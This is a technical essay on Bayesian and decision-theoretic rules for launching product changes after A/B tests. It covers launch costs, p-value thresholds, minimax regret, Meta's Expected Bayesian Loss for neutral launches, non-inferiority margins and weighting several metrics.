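Ng and Imbens use a different linear loss. With one metric, a launch cost $c_1$ and a roll-back cost $c_0$, launching has a loss of $c_1-\theta$, as before, but rolling back has a loss of $c_0+\theta$ because they count the lift that the company forgoes as a loss. Launching has the lower expected loss if $c_1-m_1<c_0+m_1$, so the posterior mean $m_1$ has to exceed only half of the cost difference, $(c_1-c_0)/2$.

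| Loss function | Loss if launched | Loss if rolled back | Launch if | Decision with m₁ = 0.173 and a net cost of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-back scores zero | c − θ | 0 | m₁ > c | Roll back |
| Symmetric | c₁ − θ | c₀ + θ | m₁ > (c₁ − c₀)/2 | Launch |

For most companies the first row is right. If purchases would be 0.173% higher with the change than without it, launching brings in 0.173 more than rolling back, which does not justify a cost of 0.20. The symmetric loss counts the same purchases twice, as a gain of 0.173 from launching and a loss of 0.173 from rolling back, but it counts the cost only once.

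The difference between launching and rolling back is sometimes really $2\theta$. If a rival would copy a good idea that the company dropped, and take sales of $\theta$ from it, rolling back would leave the company $\theta$ worse off than it is today. The loss is also symmetric if the company measures from the middle of the experiment, when half of its users have the change. Launching then raises the metric by $\theta/2$ and rolling back lowers it by $\theta/2$, so the difference is only $\theta$, and with the full cost included the rule is again $m_1>c$. A team that prefers Ng and Imbens's form can get the same rule by doubling the costs it enters.

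The issue does not arise in Ng and Imbens's examples, which set $c_0=c_1$. With equal costs, launching has the lower expected loss under both loss functions whenever the posterior mean is positive. Ng and Imbens advise using only the sign of the expected loss, because its size does not translate directly into savings. That advice is safe when the costs are equal, but when they differ, the sign depends on the scale of the effect relative to the cost. With the example's prior and standard error and a net cost of 0.20, the two loss functions would lead to different decisions in about 10% of experiments.

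### The rule as a cut-off on the observed lift

Since the posterior mean rises with the observed lift, the rule amounts to a cut-off on the lift. Setting the posterior mean equal to $c$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$x^*=c+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau_0^2}\,(c-m_0)$$

Without a cost this is $-m_0\sigma^2/\tau_0^2$, which is Theorem 2 of Goldberg and Johndrow. They arrive at it from the other direction, by asking which cut-off $\beta$ has the lowest Bayes risk. With $m(x)$ again for the overall density of the data, a rule that launches when $x>\beta$ has the Bayes risk

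$$r(\beta)=-\int_\beta^\infty E[\theta\mid x]\,m(x)\,dx,\qquad r'(\beta)=m(\beta)\,E[\theta\mid x=\beta]$$

While the posterior mean at the cut-off is negative, raising the cut-off lowers the risk because it removes bad launches. Once the posterior mean is positive, raising the cut-off further removes good launches and raises the risk. The risk is therefore lowest where the posterior mean at the cut-off is zero.

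In the example, the cut-off for the observed lift is $0.10\times0.25/0.16=0.156$ without a launch cost. With a launch cost of 0.20, it is 0.669, more than three times the cost, because shrinkage and the pessimistic prior both make the estimated effect smaller than the observed lift.

The formula applies only to a normal prior. Goldberg and Johndrow also calculated cut-offs for a heavy-tailed t prior with parameters fitted to eBay's experiments. As they made the prior mean more negative, the cut-off first rose, more slowly than with a normal prior, and then fell back towards zero. A heavy-tailed prior barely shrinks estimates far from its centre, so if most changes were clearly bad, a positive result would be far enough from the centre to be credible.

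Sudijono and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a p-value threshold can give the same decisions. For any prior and any increasing measure of value $u$, there is a threshold $\alpha$ such that $p\le\alpha$ exactly when the posterior expectation of $u(\theta)$ is positive. With normal noise, the derivative of that expectation with respect to $x$ is proportional to the posterior covariance of $u(\theta)$ and $\theta$, which is positive because both increase together. The expectation therefore crosses zero at most once as $x$ rises. The one-sided p-value falls as $x$ rises, so the crossing corresponds to a single p-value.

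In the example, the p-value threshold for launching is 0.38 without a launch cost and 0.09 with a cost of 0.20. The experiment's p-value of 0.115 is low enough to launch without the cost but not with it. A platform that already calculates p-values could adopt the expected-loss rule by changing only its threshold, but the correct threshold depends on the prior, the cost and the standard error. With the example's prior, the threshold varies as follows.

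| Standard error | Lift needed, no cost | p-value threshold, no cost | Lift needed, cost 0.20 | p-value threshold, cost 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.27 | 2.075 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.38 | 0.669 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.44 | 0.317 | 0.102 |
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.48 | 0.219 | 0.014 |

Without a cost, the threshold approaches 0.5 as the experiment grows. Sudijono and colleagues worry that this gives teams a reason to ask for more users than the company would want, since a larger test is easier to pass. The incentive is weak in the example, where 34% of changes would pass at a standard error of 0.50 and at most 40% with unlimited data.

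With a launch cost, the threshold for launching is strict when the experiment is either very noisy or very precise. A very noisy experiment provides little information, so the prior dominates. A very precise one can detect real lifts that are smaller than the launch cost. For example, with a standard error of 0.10, an observed lift of 0.20 has a p-value of 0.023, but its posterior mean of 0.182 is below a launch cost of 0.20. The expected-loss rule is therefore sometimes stricter than the usual test.

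### The case against deciding by significance or probability

In health economics, Karl Claxton made the best-known argument against basing decisions on significance. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), he argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. The service has to provide one treatment or the other, so keeping the old one because the difference isn't significant is also a choice, and patients lose the expected benefit of the new one in the meantime. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* restates this position and defines net benefit as the treatment's effect times the money value of a unit of effect, minus its cost. Choosing the treatment with the higher expected net benefit is the same as applying the linear launch rule, but with different units.

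In Claxton's argument, uncertainty still matters for deciding whether more evidence is worth collecting. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on statistical models for medical predictions, illustrates this with a statistician choosing between two bus routes. It makes sense to take the route that looks better on the data so far and to record the journey times for the next trip. Insisting on statistical significance before using a better prediction model could require samples in the millions and would delay improvements in care.

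The argument transfers well to online experiments, where one of two versions must also run tomorrow. It requires the expected benefit to come from a credible posterior, because chance too often inflates raw estimates from noisy tests. It also requires the net benefit to account for every drawback of adopting the change, including the difficulty of reversing a launch once the control group is gone.

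*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts another objection, Manski and Tetenov's criticism of the error rates used in clinical trials. By convention, trials allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10–20% chance of missing a useful one, but the theory of testing gives no reason why someone who cares about patients should tolerate the second error more than the first.

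Some teams launch when the posterior probability of a positive lift passes a threshold such as 95%. This is easier to explain than a p-value, but with a flat prior it is the same rule as p < 0.05. It also ignores the size of the gains and losses. Suppose a change has a 90% chance of raising the metric by 0.1 and a 10% chance of lowering it by 2. Its expected lift is −0.11. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* makes the general point for medical research: the higher the ratio of benefit to harm, the less certain one has to be before acting. If a good change gains $B$ and a bad one loses $H$, launching has a positive expected gain when the probability of a good change exceeds $H/(B+H)$. This threshold is about 95% in the example, but it varies between changes because it depends on the ratio of $B$ to $H$.

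When the posterior is normal and launching is free, the posterior mean is positive exactly when the probability of a positive lift exceeds 50%, so a 50% threshold gives the same decisions as the linear rule. This is no longer true when the prior gives positive probability to an effect of exactly zero. Under a prior in which 70% of changes do nothing and the overall variance is 0.16, the example's result gives a 24% probability that the change helps, a 5% probability that it harms, and otherwise no effect. Any threshold above 24% would block the launch, even though the posterior mean is 0.12 and a free launch is therefore worthwhile.

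### Significance as protection against hidden costs

People who defend a strict threshold usually argue that launches have costs the model omits. The example supports this argument. The table below gives the average net gain per experiment, in points of lift, over a long series of experiments with the example's prior and standard error.

| Rule | If launches cost nothing | If each launch costs 0.20 |
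|---|---|---|
| Launch if posterior mean exceeds the true cost | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Launch if posterior mean exceeds zero | 0.058 | −0.011 |
| Launch if p < 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

The 0.05 significance rule loses half of the available gain if launching is free, but does almost as well as the best rule if each launch costs 0.20. At that cost, a team that minimized its expected loss but left out the launch cost would do worse than one that never launched anything. The case for replacing significance with expected loss therefore depends on how accurately the company estimates its launch costs.

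One can work backwards from the threshold to the launch cost that would justify it. In the example, p < 0.05 is the best rule if a launch costs 0.26. Sudijono and colleagues calculated this cost for a Netflix programme and found it roughly equivalent to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. They consider that realistic for some ideas but not others.

The defence is weak because the cost implied by p < 0.05 changes with the size of the experiment. It is 0.26 at a standard error of 0.50, 0.15 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05, even though the number of users in a test doesn't affect how much the feature costs to maintain. A company that fears hidden costs would do better to estimate them roughly and use the same figure in every experiment. If the true cost in the example were 0.20, an estimate of 0.15 would be much closer than zero.

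Another worry is false positives. With a p-value threshold of 0.38, a company would launch 38% of the changes that have no effect. Under the example's prior, 31% of the changes it launched would do some harm. But the harmful ones would lower the metric by 0.21 on average, while the others would raise it by 0.34. Sudijono and colleagues also stress that most false positives have small effects.

If teams build their next ideas on a false positive, it may do more harm by misleading them than through the product change itself. Sudijono and colleagues reply that a company can launch any change with a positive expected return, but treat a result as knowledge and invest in follow-up ideas only if it is statistically significant. They also say that hardly anyone has studied how false positives affect later innovation. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell how strongly this worry supports strict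 thresholds.

Goldberg and Johndrow suggest another reason why the 0.05 threshold has survived. Teams often adjust a failed change and test it again until some version passes. With a threshold near 0.5, most useless ideas would pass within a few attempts. A strict threshold reduces this problem, but crudely. If the company keeps the earlier results and the versions are nearly the same, it can do better by combining their results in one posterior, where the earlier failures will pull the mean down.

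### Deciding without a prior

A new product has no past experiments from which to estimate a prior. *Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria* (Joo and Chiong, 2025, *Management Science*) offers a rule that does not need one. For each possible true effect, regret is the probability of the wrong decision times the size of the effect. The minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret across all possible effects. Under a large-sample ("asymptotic") approximation, the rule is to choose the treatment whenever its estimated effect is positive.

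To see why, suppose the true lift $\theta$ is positive. A team that launches on any positive estimate will wrongly roll back with probability $\Phi(-\theta/\sigma)$, so its regret is $\theta\,\Phi(-\theta/\sigma)$. Regret is small for tiny lifts because missing them hardly matters, and for large lifts because the team rarely misses them. It peaks at $0.17\sigma$, when $\theta=0.75\sigma$. Negative lifts give the same figures by symmetry.

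No other rule has a lower maximum regret. Sudijono and colleagues prove this with an artificial prior that gives equal probability to lifts of $+0.75\sigma$ and $-0.75\sigma$. Launching on a positive estimate is the best rule for that prior, and its average regret is $0.17\sigma$. Every other rule therefore has an average regret of at least $0.17\sigma$ under the same prior, and a rule's maximum regret can't be below its average.

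In the example, the maximum regret is 0.085 for launching whenever the estimated lift is positive. For the 0.05 rule, it is 0.42, which occurs when the true lift is 0.73, because the rule would miss a lift of that size 57% of the time. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a similar ratio for a medical trial with 145 patients in each group, where the maximum regret is 0.01 for choosing the treatment with the better average and 0.05 for using a significance test.

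A cut-off of zero is correct only if the metric already includes the cost of launching. Joo and Chiong describe minimizing the net loss from wrong decisions, with revenue or profit as typical metrics. In a companion paper on tests with several treatments, *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, Joo (2025) defines regret from the average outcomes, with no separate cost term. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, state that their effect is net of implementation costs. If the metric is conversion and a launch costs 0.20, the minimax rule is therefore to launch when the observed lift exceeds 0.20. The example's lift of 0.60 is well above that cut-off, so the minimax rule would still lead to a launch, whereas the rule with a prior would lead to a roll-back.

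The value of a prior depends heavily on the launch cost. If the example's prior is right and the launch cost is zero, the minimax rule launches on every positive estimate and earns an average of 0.055 per experiment, only 5% less than the best rule. With a launch cost of 0.20 and the corresponding cut-off, it loses an average of 0.007 per experiment, because it doesn't discount estimates inflated by luck and so launches too many changes that don't recover the launch cost. The minimax rule is a sensible default for a new programme with low launch costs. Where launch costs are high, even a rough prior is probably better than none.

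Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes two further limits. The guarantee covers the average over repeated experiments, not the result at hand, and the worst case that drives the rule may be implausible. The exact minimax rule for small samples with yes-or-no outcomes illustrates the second limit. As *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) presents it, the rule compares buyers minus non-buyers in each group. If 2 of 48 treated users and 3 of 52 control users buy, the treatment has the lower conversion rate, but the rule selects it because the control group has three more non-buyers and only one more buyer. The worst cases behind this rule have success rates on either side of 50%, where a non-buyer is as informative as a buyer, but hardly any website has such a conversion rate.

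The positive-estimate rule also applies only to a choice between two versions. With three or more versions whose estimates differ in precision, Joo finds that picking the highest average no longer minimizes the maximum regret, and that a noisier version needs a larger lead to be chosen. A company with a prior can account for the differences in precision by calculating a posterior mean for each version, which shrinks the noisiest estimates the most. It then launches the version with the highest posterior mean if that mean exceeds the launch cost.

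## Loss functions that weigh harm more heavily than gain

With a linear loss, the spread of the posterior doesn't affect the choice between launch and roll-back. That changes if a lift of −0.2 hurts the company more than a lift of 0.2 helps it. For instance, customers who leave because of a broken checkout may stay away after the company repairs it. A wider posterior with the same mean increases the expected harm, and the extra expected gain no longer makes up for it.

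### A penalty on each unit of harm

Sudijono and colleagues describe this preference with a single number, $b$, which adds a penalty to every unit of harm:

$$u(\theta)=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if }\theta\ge 0\\(1+b)\,\theta & \text{if }\theta<0\end{cases}$$

At $b=0$ the utility is linear, and at $b=1$ harm counts double. Let $H$ be the expected harm, the posterior average of $\max(0,-\theta)$. This is the expected opportunity loss of a free launch, which came to 0.057 in the example. Launching has an average utility of $m_1-bH$ and rolling back has a utility of zero, so the company should launch if

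$$m_1>bH$$

In the example, $0.173/0.0567=3.05$, so the company should launch if $b$ is below about 3.05, that is, if it weighs harm less than about four times as heavily as an equal gain. A launch cost is subtracted from the numerator, so a cost of 0.10 would lower the limit on $b$ to 1.29.

The spread of the posterior now strongly affects the decision. With the same mean of 0.173 and a standard deviation of 1.00, the company should launch only if $b$ is below 0.54. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is about 50,000, because hardly any of the posterior lies below zero.

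A larger penalty raises the lift that the experiment has to show. With the example's prior and standard error, the cut-offs are as follows.

| Penalty b | Weight of harm relative to gain | Observed lift needed | Equivalent p-value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.38 |
| 0.955 | 1.955 | 0.370 | 0.23 |
| 3.05 | 4.05 | 0.600 | 0.115 |
| 7.3 | 8.3 | 0.822 | 0.05 |

The second row uses the average person's loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains on average. A company that used this weight would still launch the change in the example by a comfortable margin.

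A company probably should not weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. One that runs hundreds of experiments receives the sum of their effects, so a small loss on one launch and an equal gain on another cancel out. A penalty makes more sense when harm has consequences that the metric misses, such as customers who never come back or a breached contract. The company can then at least try to estimate how large $b$ should be.

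Ng and Imbens suggest another way to protect a metric, which is to inflate its value relative to the others. This multiplies gains and harms alike, so with several metrics, a gain on the protected metric would also count for more. With one metric and no launch cost, it would not change any decision.

The 0.05 rule implies a strong aversion to harm. Sudijono and colleagues calculated that it would be the best rule for one Netflix programme, with five million users per test, if $b$ were about 60. In the running example, $b$ would need to be only 7.3, but that rises to 57 if the standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Like the hidden launch costs that might justify the rule, the implied aversion depends on how many users were in the test, although people's actual dislike of harm doesn't depend on that number.

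A team without a prior can also weigh harm more heavily. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, starts from the minimax-regret rule but multiplies the regret from harmful launches by a factor $K$, which plays the same role as $1+b$. Each cut-off on the estimate has a worst-case regret from launching bad changes and another from missing good ones, and the best cut-off makes $K$ times the first equal to the second. This cut-off is zero when $K=1$ and rises with $K$. Opocher reports that a one-sided 0.05 test is the best rule of this kind when $K$ is about 102, and a 0.01 test when $K$ is about 970. The example's estimate is 1.2 standard errors above zero, so the rule launches for any $K$ below about 27. The Bayesian limit of 4.05 is much lower because the example's prior is pessimistic and the minimax rule doesn't use it.

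### Launches that are meant to change nothing

Harm matters most in experiments where nobody expects a gain. Nettiksimmons, a data scientist at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, gives several examples in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019): moving to a cheaper service for detecting stolen credit cards, replacing a data source that is about to disappear, or adopting a modelling approach that is easier to work with. The benefit of these changes lies outside the metric, and the team runs the experiment to check that the metric doesn't get worse. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), by Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, calls these neutral launches. It says that they include code migrations and infrastructure work, and that they make up a growing share of experiments as ideas become cheaper to build.

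According to Alcain and colleagues, most platforms treat a neutral launch as safe if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. Suppose one migration has an estimated lift of −0.60% with a standard error of 0.50%. Its interval runs from −1.58% to 0.38%, so it passes. A second migration has an estimated lift of −0.05% with a standard error of 0.02%. Its interval runs from −0.09% to −0.01%, so it fails. The rule thus approves a change that may well lower the metric by more than half a percent and rejects one that almost certainly lowers it by less than a tenth of a percent. Collecting less data also makes a harmful migration more likely to pass, because it widens the interval.

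The rule treats a lack of significance as evidence of no effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) warns against this, although the decisions it reports rely mainly on significant results.

### Expected Bayesian Loss

Alcain and colleagues propose to judge neutral launches by their expected harm instead. Their loss function for launching is $\max(0,-\theta)$, which counts harm and ignores gain. They call its posterior average the Expected Bayesian Loss, or EBL. It is the quantity $H$ above, and it splits into two factors:

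$$\text{EBL}=P(\theta<0\mid x)\times E(-\theta\mid\theta<0,\,x)$$

The first factor is the chance of harm, and the second is the average severity of harm when it occurs. In the running example, a 29% chance of harm times an average severity of 0.196 gives 0.057.

To make the measure easy to adopt, Alcain and colleagues use a flat prior, so the opportunity-loss formula needs only the estimate $x$ and its standard error $\sigma$:

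$$\text{EBL}=\sigma\,g\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right),\qquad g(u)=\phi(u)-u\,\Phi(-u)$$

A platform can calculate the EBL from any confidence interval it already reports. The EBL is 0.63 for the first migration above and 0.05 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

The platform compares the EBL with two thresholds. It blocks the launch if the EBL is above the higher threshold, sends it to people for review if the EBL is between the two, and lets it go ahead if the EBL is below the lower one. A company willing to accept harm up to a margin $\Delta$ can replace the loss with $\max(0,-\theta-\Delta)$, which counts only the harm beyond that margin.

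A threshold on the probability of harm ignores how bad the harm could be, though it would be simpler than a loss function. The following two tests have the same probability of harm.

| | Estimated lift | Standard error | Chance of harm | Average severity | EBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise test | 0.10 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Noisy test | 1.00 | 2.00 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |

The noisy test has ten times the expected harm. Hayden and Armitage make the same comparison at Autotrader, using two posteriors with the same probability of an improvement but different widths. A threshold on the probability alone is right only when the size of the harm doesn't matter. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives such a threshold for approving manufacturing processes, where accepting a bad process has one fixed cost and rejecting a good one has another.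 The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, as it does when the gain and loss from a launch are fixed.

Although EBL is a Bayesian quantity, it has error rates like those of an ordinary test. It falls steadily as the estimate rises, so a blocking threshold $T$ amounts to a cut-off on the estimate. Let $k=g^{-1}(T/\sigma)$ be that cut-off in standard errors. The platform blocks the launch when $x/\sigma<k$. Over repeated experiments $x/\sigma$ has a normal distribution with mean $\theta/\sigma$ and variance 1, which gives

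$$P(\text{block}\mid\theta=0)=\Phi(k),\qquad P(\text{not block}\mid\theta=-\Delta)=1-\Phi\!\left(k+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first is the rate of blocking changes that have no effect, and the second is the rate of letting through changes whose harm is exactly $\Delta$. The inverse $g^{-1}$ has no closed form, but it is easy to compute numerically.

With a fixed threshold $T$, the platform blocks a larger share of harmless changes as the standard error rises. If $T$ is 1.00, it blocks 3% of them at a standard error of 0.52 and 20% at 1.05. At standard errors above 2.5, it blocks even a change with an estimated lift of zero. Alcain and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since teams can no longer get a change launched by running a test too small to detect harm.

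### Seventeen experiments at Meta

Nobody knows which past neutral launches were harmless, so Alcain and colleagues compared EBL with the decisions of an expert committee. The committee had launched 14 experiments and blocked 3, and 4 more were pending. A blocking threshold of 100 basis points, or 1.00 percentage points of lift, reproduced all 17 decisions. After further discussion with the experts, Alcain and colleagues set the review threshold at 30 basis points.

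They had chosen the blocking threshold to fit the committee's decisions, so they also ran a leave-one-out check, predicting each experiment's outcome from the others. EBL matched the committee's decisions on all 14 launches and 2 of the 3 blocked experiments. A threshold of 80% on the plain probability of harm scored the same in both the original fit and the check.

This is very little evidence. With 2 out of 3 correct, an exact 95% interval for the true rate of agreement on blocked launches runs from 9% to 99%, and for the 14 launches the lower bound is 77%. A rule that launched everything would have agreed with the committee 14 times out of 17. The committee's decisions are also opinions about harm, so if the committee was too lenient, a rule that copies it will be too. Alcain and colleagues give no score for the rule they want to replace, which requires the interval to contain zero.

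EBL was almost bound to tie with the probability of harm, because the two rank experiments identically when all standard errors are equal, and in this cohort the largest was only about twice the smallest. Alcain and colleagues acknowledge this. The case for preferring EBL therefore depends on the argument about noisy tests, which is sound but gets no further support from the data.

The thresholds also show how the policy would behave. In this cohort, an EBL of 100 basis points corresponds to an 80% probability of harm, and an EBL of 30 basis points to a 40% probability. Both pairs imply a standard error of about 1.05%. At that standard error, the platform would block 20% of changes that have no effect and send another 40% to review. Of changes that lower the metric by 1%, it would block 54% and release 11% without review. The tests were too small to distinguish a harmless migration from one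 that lowers the metric by 1%, and a better formula wouldn't fix that.

### What the threshold has to stand for

A rule that looks only at harm can't say whether a launch is worthwhile, because it leaves out the reason for launching. Suppose a migration saves engineering work worth $V$ in the metric's units. This is a negative launch cost, so the linear rule is to launch if $m_1>-V$. The posterior mean equals the expected gain $G$, the average of $\max(0,\theta)$, minus the expected harm $H$. The two rules are therefore

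$$\text{linear: launch if } H<V+G,\qquad\text{EBL: launch if } H<T$$

If the company sets $T$ equal to $V$, the EBL rule compares the harm with the benefit of the migration but gives no credit for any improvement in the metric. Alcain and colleagues intend something like this, since they describe the blocking threshold as a statement that launches of a given kind are worth up to that much harm. But a single threshold for a whole class of launches allows as much harm from a migration that saves one engineer a week as from one that replaces a failing data centre. The comparison of expected losses needs a separate $V$ for each launch, even if only a rough guess. When a launch goes to review, people can make that comparison themselves, which is probably the best use of the number.

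Ignoring $G$ can also lead to odd decisions. If a migration is worth 0.30, an EBL threshold of 0.30 blocks the noisy test in the table above (estimated lift 1.00) and approves the precise one (estimated lift 0.10). Yet if the estimates are taken at face value, the noisy test has a much higher expected payoff (lift plus migration value), 1.30 compared with 0.40.

Few people would believe that a code migration raised the metric by 1%, which suggests that the flat prior is part of the problem. Suppose the prior instead comes from past migrations, whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected harm is then 0.03 for the precise test and 0.04 for the noisy one, and the company should launch in both cases. But this prior also removes almost all of the penalty for small tests, because a company doesn't need much data to launch a migration if migrations rarely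 do much harm.

Such a narrow prior is dangerous if migrations occasionally break something. An estimated lift of −3.00 with a standard error of 1.05 would shrink to −0.03, and the platform would approve a migration that might do serious harm. Alcain and colleagues warn that EBL depends heavily on the shape of the posterior's lower tail, and they plan to combine it with hybrid shrinkage, which barely changes extreme estimates.

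The committee's decisions imply an estimate of $V$. At a standard error of 1.05, an EBL of 1.00 corresponds to an estimated lift of −0.88. With a flat prior, a linear rule that valued each launch at 0.88 would therefore block the same experiments. So would a fixed-cost rule that treats blocking a harmless change as four times as bad as launching a harmful one, because it blocks a launch when the probability of harm exceeds 80%. Either the committee thought these launches were worth nearly 1% of the metric, or it was more tolerant of harm than it realised. The 17 decisions fit all of these rules equally well because the experiments had nearly equal standard errors.

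### Non-inferiority testing

Medicine has an older method for the same problem. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to store than the existing one, and it only has to be about as effective. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a margin $\Delta$, and asks the data to refute it:

$$H_0:\theta\le-\Delta,\qquad H_1:\theta>-\Delta$$

The company launches only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above $-\Delta$. The European Medicines Agency applies this rule to drug trials and requires the sponsor to justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds. More data makes a harmless change easier to approve, so the method doesn't reward small tests.

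The three rules place the burden of proof very differently. The table gives the share of changes that pass each rule, with a blocking threshold and a margin of 1.00. The first two columns use the standard error implied by Meta's thresholds.

| Rule | No true effect, standard error 1.05 | True lift −1.00, standard error 1.05 | True lift −0.20, standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval not wholly below zero | 98% | 84% | 2% |
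| EBL at most 1.00 | 80% | 46% | 100% |
| Non-inferiority, margin 1.00 | 16% | 2.5% | 100% |

The non-inferiority test gives the best protection against harm, but with a standard error of 1.05 it also rejects most harmless changes. Approving 80% of them would require almost nine times as many users, to bring the standard error down to 0.36. Alcain and colleagues say that teams often give up on non-inferiority testing for this reason and go back to checking whether the interval contains zero.

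Nettiksimmons calculates the sample size for a satisfaction score with a standard deviation of 1 and a margin of 0.1. If the two versions are truly equal, a 90% chance of passing the test requires 2,103 customers per group. She then writes that 1,737 would be enough if the new version were 0.01 worse, but that figure is for a version that is 0.01 better. A version that is 0.01 worse is only 0.09 from the margin, which makes it harder to distinguish from an unacceptable one, so the test requires about 2,600 customers per group.

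Airbnb chose a less demanding rule. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system that flags an experiment if the estimated harm to a metric exceeds a threshold, and also requires the standard error to be below a set fraction of that threshold, such as 0.8. For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, it can flag any significant decrease. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stops about five of them after a review. The limit on the standard error prevents the worst abuse of small tests, but a change whose true harm is exactly at the threshold still has a 50% chance of passing the harm check.

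Setting the margin in a non-inferiority test, like setting the threshold for EBL, means deciding how much harm to accept in exchange for the launch. Nettiksimmons cites a useful check from the European drug regulators. If the interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and zero, the new version is clearly worse, but by less than the margin. If the team would be unhappy to launch it in that case, the margin is too wide. She adds that the margin must be smaller than the improvement the existing version brought when it was introduced. Otherwise, the company could replace a useful feature with one that does nothing and still call it non-inferior.

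Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, thinks most of the benefit comes from this discussion, because a team that sets a margin has to say what harm it will accept and for what gain. New teams at Spotify usually start by checking only for significant harm, and almost all of them move on to non-inferiority tests within a year. Spotify advises against skipping the first stage, since inexperienced teams tend to choose margins so wide that every change passes or so narrow that harmless changes are blocked.

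Even a well-chosen margin is a cruder guide than a comparison of expected losses. If the margin equals the benefit $V$, the test requires 97.5% confidence that the launch is worthwhile, however small the possible loss. In the fixed-cost terms above, this treats the loss from a bad launch as 39 times the loss from missing a good one. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, defend hypothesis tests on the practical grounds that most experimenters already understand them but don't know decision theory, and that a large company can't put an expert in it on every team. This objection has less force against EBL than against most of decision theory, since a platform can calculate EBL from the interval it already shows. Choosing the threshold is harder, but choosing a non-inferiority margin takes the same judgement.

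## Trading several metrics against one another

A launch often improves one metric and harms another. Ng and Imbens report that in Amazon's supply chain, a policy that raises revenue may also require more investment, so some stakeholders want to launch it and others don't. Amazon's teams estimated the effect on each metric separately. They had no method for combining the estimates and no overall measure of business performance, so people had to settle each conflict by judgement.

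Ng and Imbens propose giving each metric a trade-off weight, the value of one unit of that metric relative to the others. Metrics that the company wants to reduce get a negative weight. Let $\lambda_j$ be the weight of metric $j$, $\bar\theta_j$ the posterior mean of the effect on it, and $c$ the net launch cost. If rolling back has a loss of zero, the expected loss of launching is

$$\rho(\text{launch}\mid x)=c-\sum_j\lambda_j\bar\theta_j$$

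and the company should launch if the weighted sum of posterior means exceeds $c$.

Suppose the change in the running example also affects retention, the share of customers who come back within a month. The posterior mean effect is 0.173 on purchases and −0.08 on retention. If a point of retention is worth $\lambda$ points of purchases and launching is free, the company should launch if $0.173-0.08\lambda$ is positive, which is true when $\lambda$ is below about 2.2.

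### From exchange rates to weights

People find it easier to state exchange rates than weights. Ng and Imbens give the example {10, 1, −10000} for revenue, profit and investment. Under these rates, one dollar of profit is worth as much as ten dollars of revenue or 10,000 dollars less investment. A rate that is larger in magnitude means each unit of the metric matters less, so the weights are the inverses of the rates, 0.1, 1 and −0.0001.

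The table applies these rates to an invented policy.

| Metric | Effect of the policy ($) | Exchange rate | Inverse | Value in dollars of profit | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | +100 | 0.0909 |
| Profit | +50 | 1 | 1 | +50 | 0.9090 |
| Investment | +200,000 | −10,000 | −0.0001 | −20 | −0.00009 |

The policy is worth 130 dollars of profit. If the company multiplied the effects by the exchange rates instead of their inverses, it would get about minus two billion and roll back. This mistake is easy to make because Ng and Imbens first write the loss function with the vector's entries as weights and invert them only in a later formula. They also suggest setting an entry to zero to ignore a metric, which works only if the entry is a weight, because a zero exchange rate has no inverse.

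The later formula also normalises the weights, so that their absolute values add up to one. With $r_j$ for the exchange rates,

$$\lambda_j=\frac{1/r_j}{\sum_k 1/|r_k|}$$

The vector [1, 99] becomes [0.99, 0.01], and {10, 1, −10000} becomes the last column of the table.

Normalising divides every weight by the same positive number, so it can change the decision only when launching has a cost. With the normalised weights, the policy's value is 118 dollars instead of 130, so if launching costs 125 dollars, the company would wrongly roll back. Ng and Imbens say that normalising keeps the expected impact comparable to the costs, but that is true only if the company divides the costs by the same number, here 1.1001.

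The distortion grows with the number of metrics. With ten equally valuable metrics, normalising turns the sum of the effects into their average, so a launch cost counts ten times too much. The result also depends on the units. For example, measuring investment in thousands of dollars changes its exchange rate to −10 and lowers the policy's normalised value from 118 to 108. It is safer to skip the normalisation, give one metric a weight of one, and state all other weights and the launch cost in units of that metric.

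The weights also have to avoid double counting. An extra dollar of revenue usually raises profit too, so the weight on revenue should cover only its value beyond that profit, such as a larger market share.

### Two experiments at Amazon

Ng and Imbens apply the method to two real experiments, E1 and E2, assuming that launching and rolling back cost the same. In E1, the company wanted to raise metric M1 and reduce metric M2. The policy had estimated effects of −31 on M1 and +91 on M2, both in the wrong direction. With exchange rates of 20 and −100, the normalised expected loss of launching is 41. Other rates with the same signs give a loss between 31 and 91, so the company should roll back under any reasonable trade-off, even if stakeholders disagree about the weights.

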